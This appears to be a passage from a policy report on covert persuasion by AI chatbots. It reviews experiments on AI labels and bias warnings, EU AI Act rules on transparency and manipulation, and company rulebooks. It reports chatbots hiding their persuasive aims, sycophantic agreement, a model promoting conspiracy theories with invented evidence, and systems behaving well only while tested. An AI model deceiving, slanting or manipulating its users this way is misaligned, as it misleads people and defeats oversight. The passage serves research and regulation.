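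Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. This caution should slow the spread of a false belief, but it also gives friends fewer chances to object to the belief.

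### Labels that identify AI

Labelling AI-written messages is simpler than correcting them because nobody has to work out what was wrong. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

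The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, and about 1 point less than those who thought a human expert wrote the message. Neither difference was statistically significant, though almost everyone given the AI label believed it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The researchers picked policies on which few people have firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers may find convincing whoever supplies them.

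Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But a reader can judge an argument unpersuasive and still change their views because of it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) similarly found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

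A label adds even less with a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a persuasive chatbot acting on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Views moved by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout, and by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

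### Warnings about an aim or a bias

A third group in that experiment saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

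Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved half as far as people who had not. Such notices might also become less effective if users saw them every day. If a notice did halve every push, it would also halve the total effect of repeated pushes, because the maximum total is proportional to the size of one push.

However, this remedy works only if the company tells the truth about its instructions, and a company that is secretly steering its users has no reason to. It also fails if a lean comes from training, or from the assistant's habit of agreeing with its user, because then nobody has written down an aim to disclose.

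Outsiders can warn of a bias without the company's help. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists disagree with, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three exchanges.

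| Warning before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the politics of OpenAI's head | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who gave up their view completely, from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. People who read it wrote and argued more. A fourth group read only that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and this had no detectable effect.

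A specific warning works better, but it reduces a chatbot's influence just as much when the chatbot is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants became more resistant to the consensus of economists and somewhat less trusting of AI in general. The strongest warning was true but one-sided, because it gave each party only the facts that would make it suspicious. Republicans read that Sam Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A politician could use the same method to make people distrust accurate answers that he dislikes.

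Warnings may also fail when the slant comes with help, as they did with the biased autocomplete assistant.

### Hearing both sides, or stating a view first

An assistant could set out the main arguments on each side before answering a political question. It could also ask what the user already thinks and keep a record of the answer. No experiment seems to have tested whether either practice protects users against a hidden lean.

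Some indirect evidence suggests that hearing the other side helps. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments amounted to an opposing case, and they worked. Watching CNN for a month also made Fox News viewers more sceptical of Fox's coverage. But a slanted assistant asked for both sides would choose the arguments for each, and could present one side weakly. A second assistant from another company would be a better check, unless both lean the same way, as the models in the *IssueBench* audit mostly did.

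Stating a view first doesn't prevent influence. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, everyone said which way they were leaning before talking to the chatbot, and it still shifted their views. But a record would let people see later that their views had shifted. The voter could look up what he thought of rent control last spring, or find that he had said he didn't know, and ask himself what had changed.

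A record of a user's earlier opinions would have to be kept where the assistant can't read or change it, because a model that knows its user's opinion may simply agree with it, and people often accept altered records of their own answers. Writing an opinion down may also make someone cling to it despite good arguments against it. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same slanted assistant and sending half of them a monthly reminder of their own earlier answers.

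### What companies must label in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a law that came into force in 2024, deals with labelling in Article 50. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Four of them matter here:

- A company that provides a chatbot must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
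- Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

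The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes a grace period for systems that were on the market before August. It ended on 2 December.

These rules work well for fabricated items. A campaign that made something like the Ossoff video for European voters would have to label it. If it left the label off, a regulator could prove the offence by looking at the video.

The rules do little about gradual influence. The notice to chatbot users only has to disclose that the system is artificial, which nearly everyone in the British experiment already knew. The European Commission says one prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and financial or health advice, but these would only repeat that the system is artificial. Text autocompletion is exempt from this duty, although slanted autocomplete has shifted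 opinions in experiments. The duty to label published text does not cover an answer that only one person reads.

A stricter rule requires AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This is a step towards disclosing an aim, but an agent that truthfully says it works for its user could still favour its maker's products.

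*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests borrowing from an EU law on political advertising. That law requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsors. If they use personal data for targeting, people must be told the logic behind it. The law does not cover chatbots. A version that did would help with paid campaigns, but not with a slant that nobody sponsored.

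### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans harmful manipulation, among other practices. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out several conditions that must all be met for the ban on manipulation to apply. The system must be on the market or in use, and it must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

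Several parts of the guidelines could apply to gradual influence. The company need not have intended manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback. Under a principle taken from consumer law, accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. The guidelines' examples of what could count as a deceptive technique include a system recognising that someone is testing it and behaving well until the test is over. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

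But the ban applies only to material distortion, which means a substantial impact "rather than a minor influence", and it does not cover lawful persuasion. A company is not responsible for incidental manipulation if it took suitable precautions. The guidelines also say authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

The ban also concerns decisions more than beliefs. When the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) urged legislators to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because each affects the other. The final text of the ban still refers to behaviour, though the guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls that criterion highly subjective and possibly difficult to apply.

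### Repeated and accumulated effects

The law recognises that harm can build up. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time". The guidelines list cumulative effects among the factors in judging whether harm is significant. They add that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and that brief, reversible effects may matter more if they occur often.

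All of these passages are about harm. The guidelines contrast material distortion with minor influence but don't say whether many minor influences can add up to a material one. A lawyer for the voter could argue that they should be counted together, since the law covers a system's effects as well as its aims. The company's lawyer would reply that each answer was harmless and that excluding minor influence would mean nothing if the answers could be added together. The guidelines cite no court ruling on this question.

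Even if the voter won that argument, he would still have to show significant harm. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though broader damage to society may make them worse. A changed opinion about rent control doesn't fit any of these types. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense.

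The ban better fits the case of the woman whose assistant kept confirming that her sister was avoiding her. Losing her family could do her serious psychological harm that built up over weeks, and she would not need to prove that anyone intended it. The guidelines give a similar example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide. She would still have to persuade an authority that the assistant's agreement was a manipulative technique rather than an incidental fault. An adviser that steered shoppers into bad purchases for its owner's profit would be an easier case, if the losses were large enough.

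The European Commission asks for a plausible causal link, which would make proof of cause less of an obstacle. Authorities can rely on scientific knowledge about what a system can do. They normally consider its likely effect on an average member of the affected group, so an experiment on thousands of users could count as evidence even though it can't show what happened to any one of them. When manipulation is highly personalised, authorities can look at an individual case instead.

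Other laws may cover what this ban misses. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that EU data protection law already requires companies to handle personal data fairly, and that the Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms. An assistant that used stored notes about someone's fears to slant its advice might break the fairness rule even if it caused no significant harm. But the rule would not cover a slant that was the same for every user, because it would involve no personal data.

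### The code of practice for powerful models

A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to describing gradual influence. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that the makers of the most powerful models must always consider. The AI Act requires these makers to assess and reduce risks to society at large, and following the code is one way to show that they have done so.

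The code's definition includes strategic distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behaviour. It focuses on influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, and it singles out long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect. No individual has to prove that they made a harmful decision. However, the word "strategic" suggests a purpose, so the code may not cover a slant that arose by accident. It also leaves the testing largely to the company, which reports to the EU's AI Office and not to its users.

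| European rule | Fabricated item | Gradual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | Not relevant to a video | Applies, but doesn't reveal a lean |
| Machine-readable marks | Help to identify a fake | Identify AI text, not its slant |
| Label on deepfakes and some published text | Good fit | Does not cover private answers |
| Ban on manipulation | Possible, if it leads to significant harm | Possible for serious harm to individuals, unlikely for political opinions |
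| Code of practice on powerful models | Partial fit, through the model's maker | Good fit if the influence is deliberate and widespread |

### Rules that companies set for themselves

The developers' own rules forbid some things that the law permits. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, treats selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception even when every statement is true. It says that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, offer balanced perspectives, and be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says that an assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. The voter's assistant would break either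 rule if the slant came from the model itself.

AI companies use their frameworks for severe risks to decide when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four main risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped it from that list and left the subject to the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. An assistant that shifted its users' views on rent control by 1 percentage point would fall far below that threshold.

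A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the month after it published the constitution. When Costello and colleagues told that model to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote them in 97 per cent of conversations, and 40.7 per cent of its claims were false. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 per cent. The people who talked to it became, on average, 14 points more sceptical of the theory. Developers can build a good deal of resistance to such instructions into a model, but in early 2026 most leading developers had not done so.

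Outsiders could discover this because they were testing what a model does when a customer tells it to mislead people, so they wrote the instructions themselves and could read every reply. A company's promise that it isn't slanting its own assistant is much harder to check, because the company controls the hidden instructions, the training data and the conversation records. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* argues that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit, since a dishonest company could otherwise disclose a false purpose. A regulator with access to the hidden instructions could check fairly quickly whether any of them concerned politics. A political lean from training would take much longer to find, because no document would mention it.
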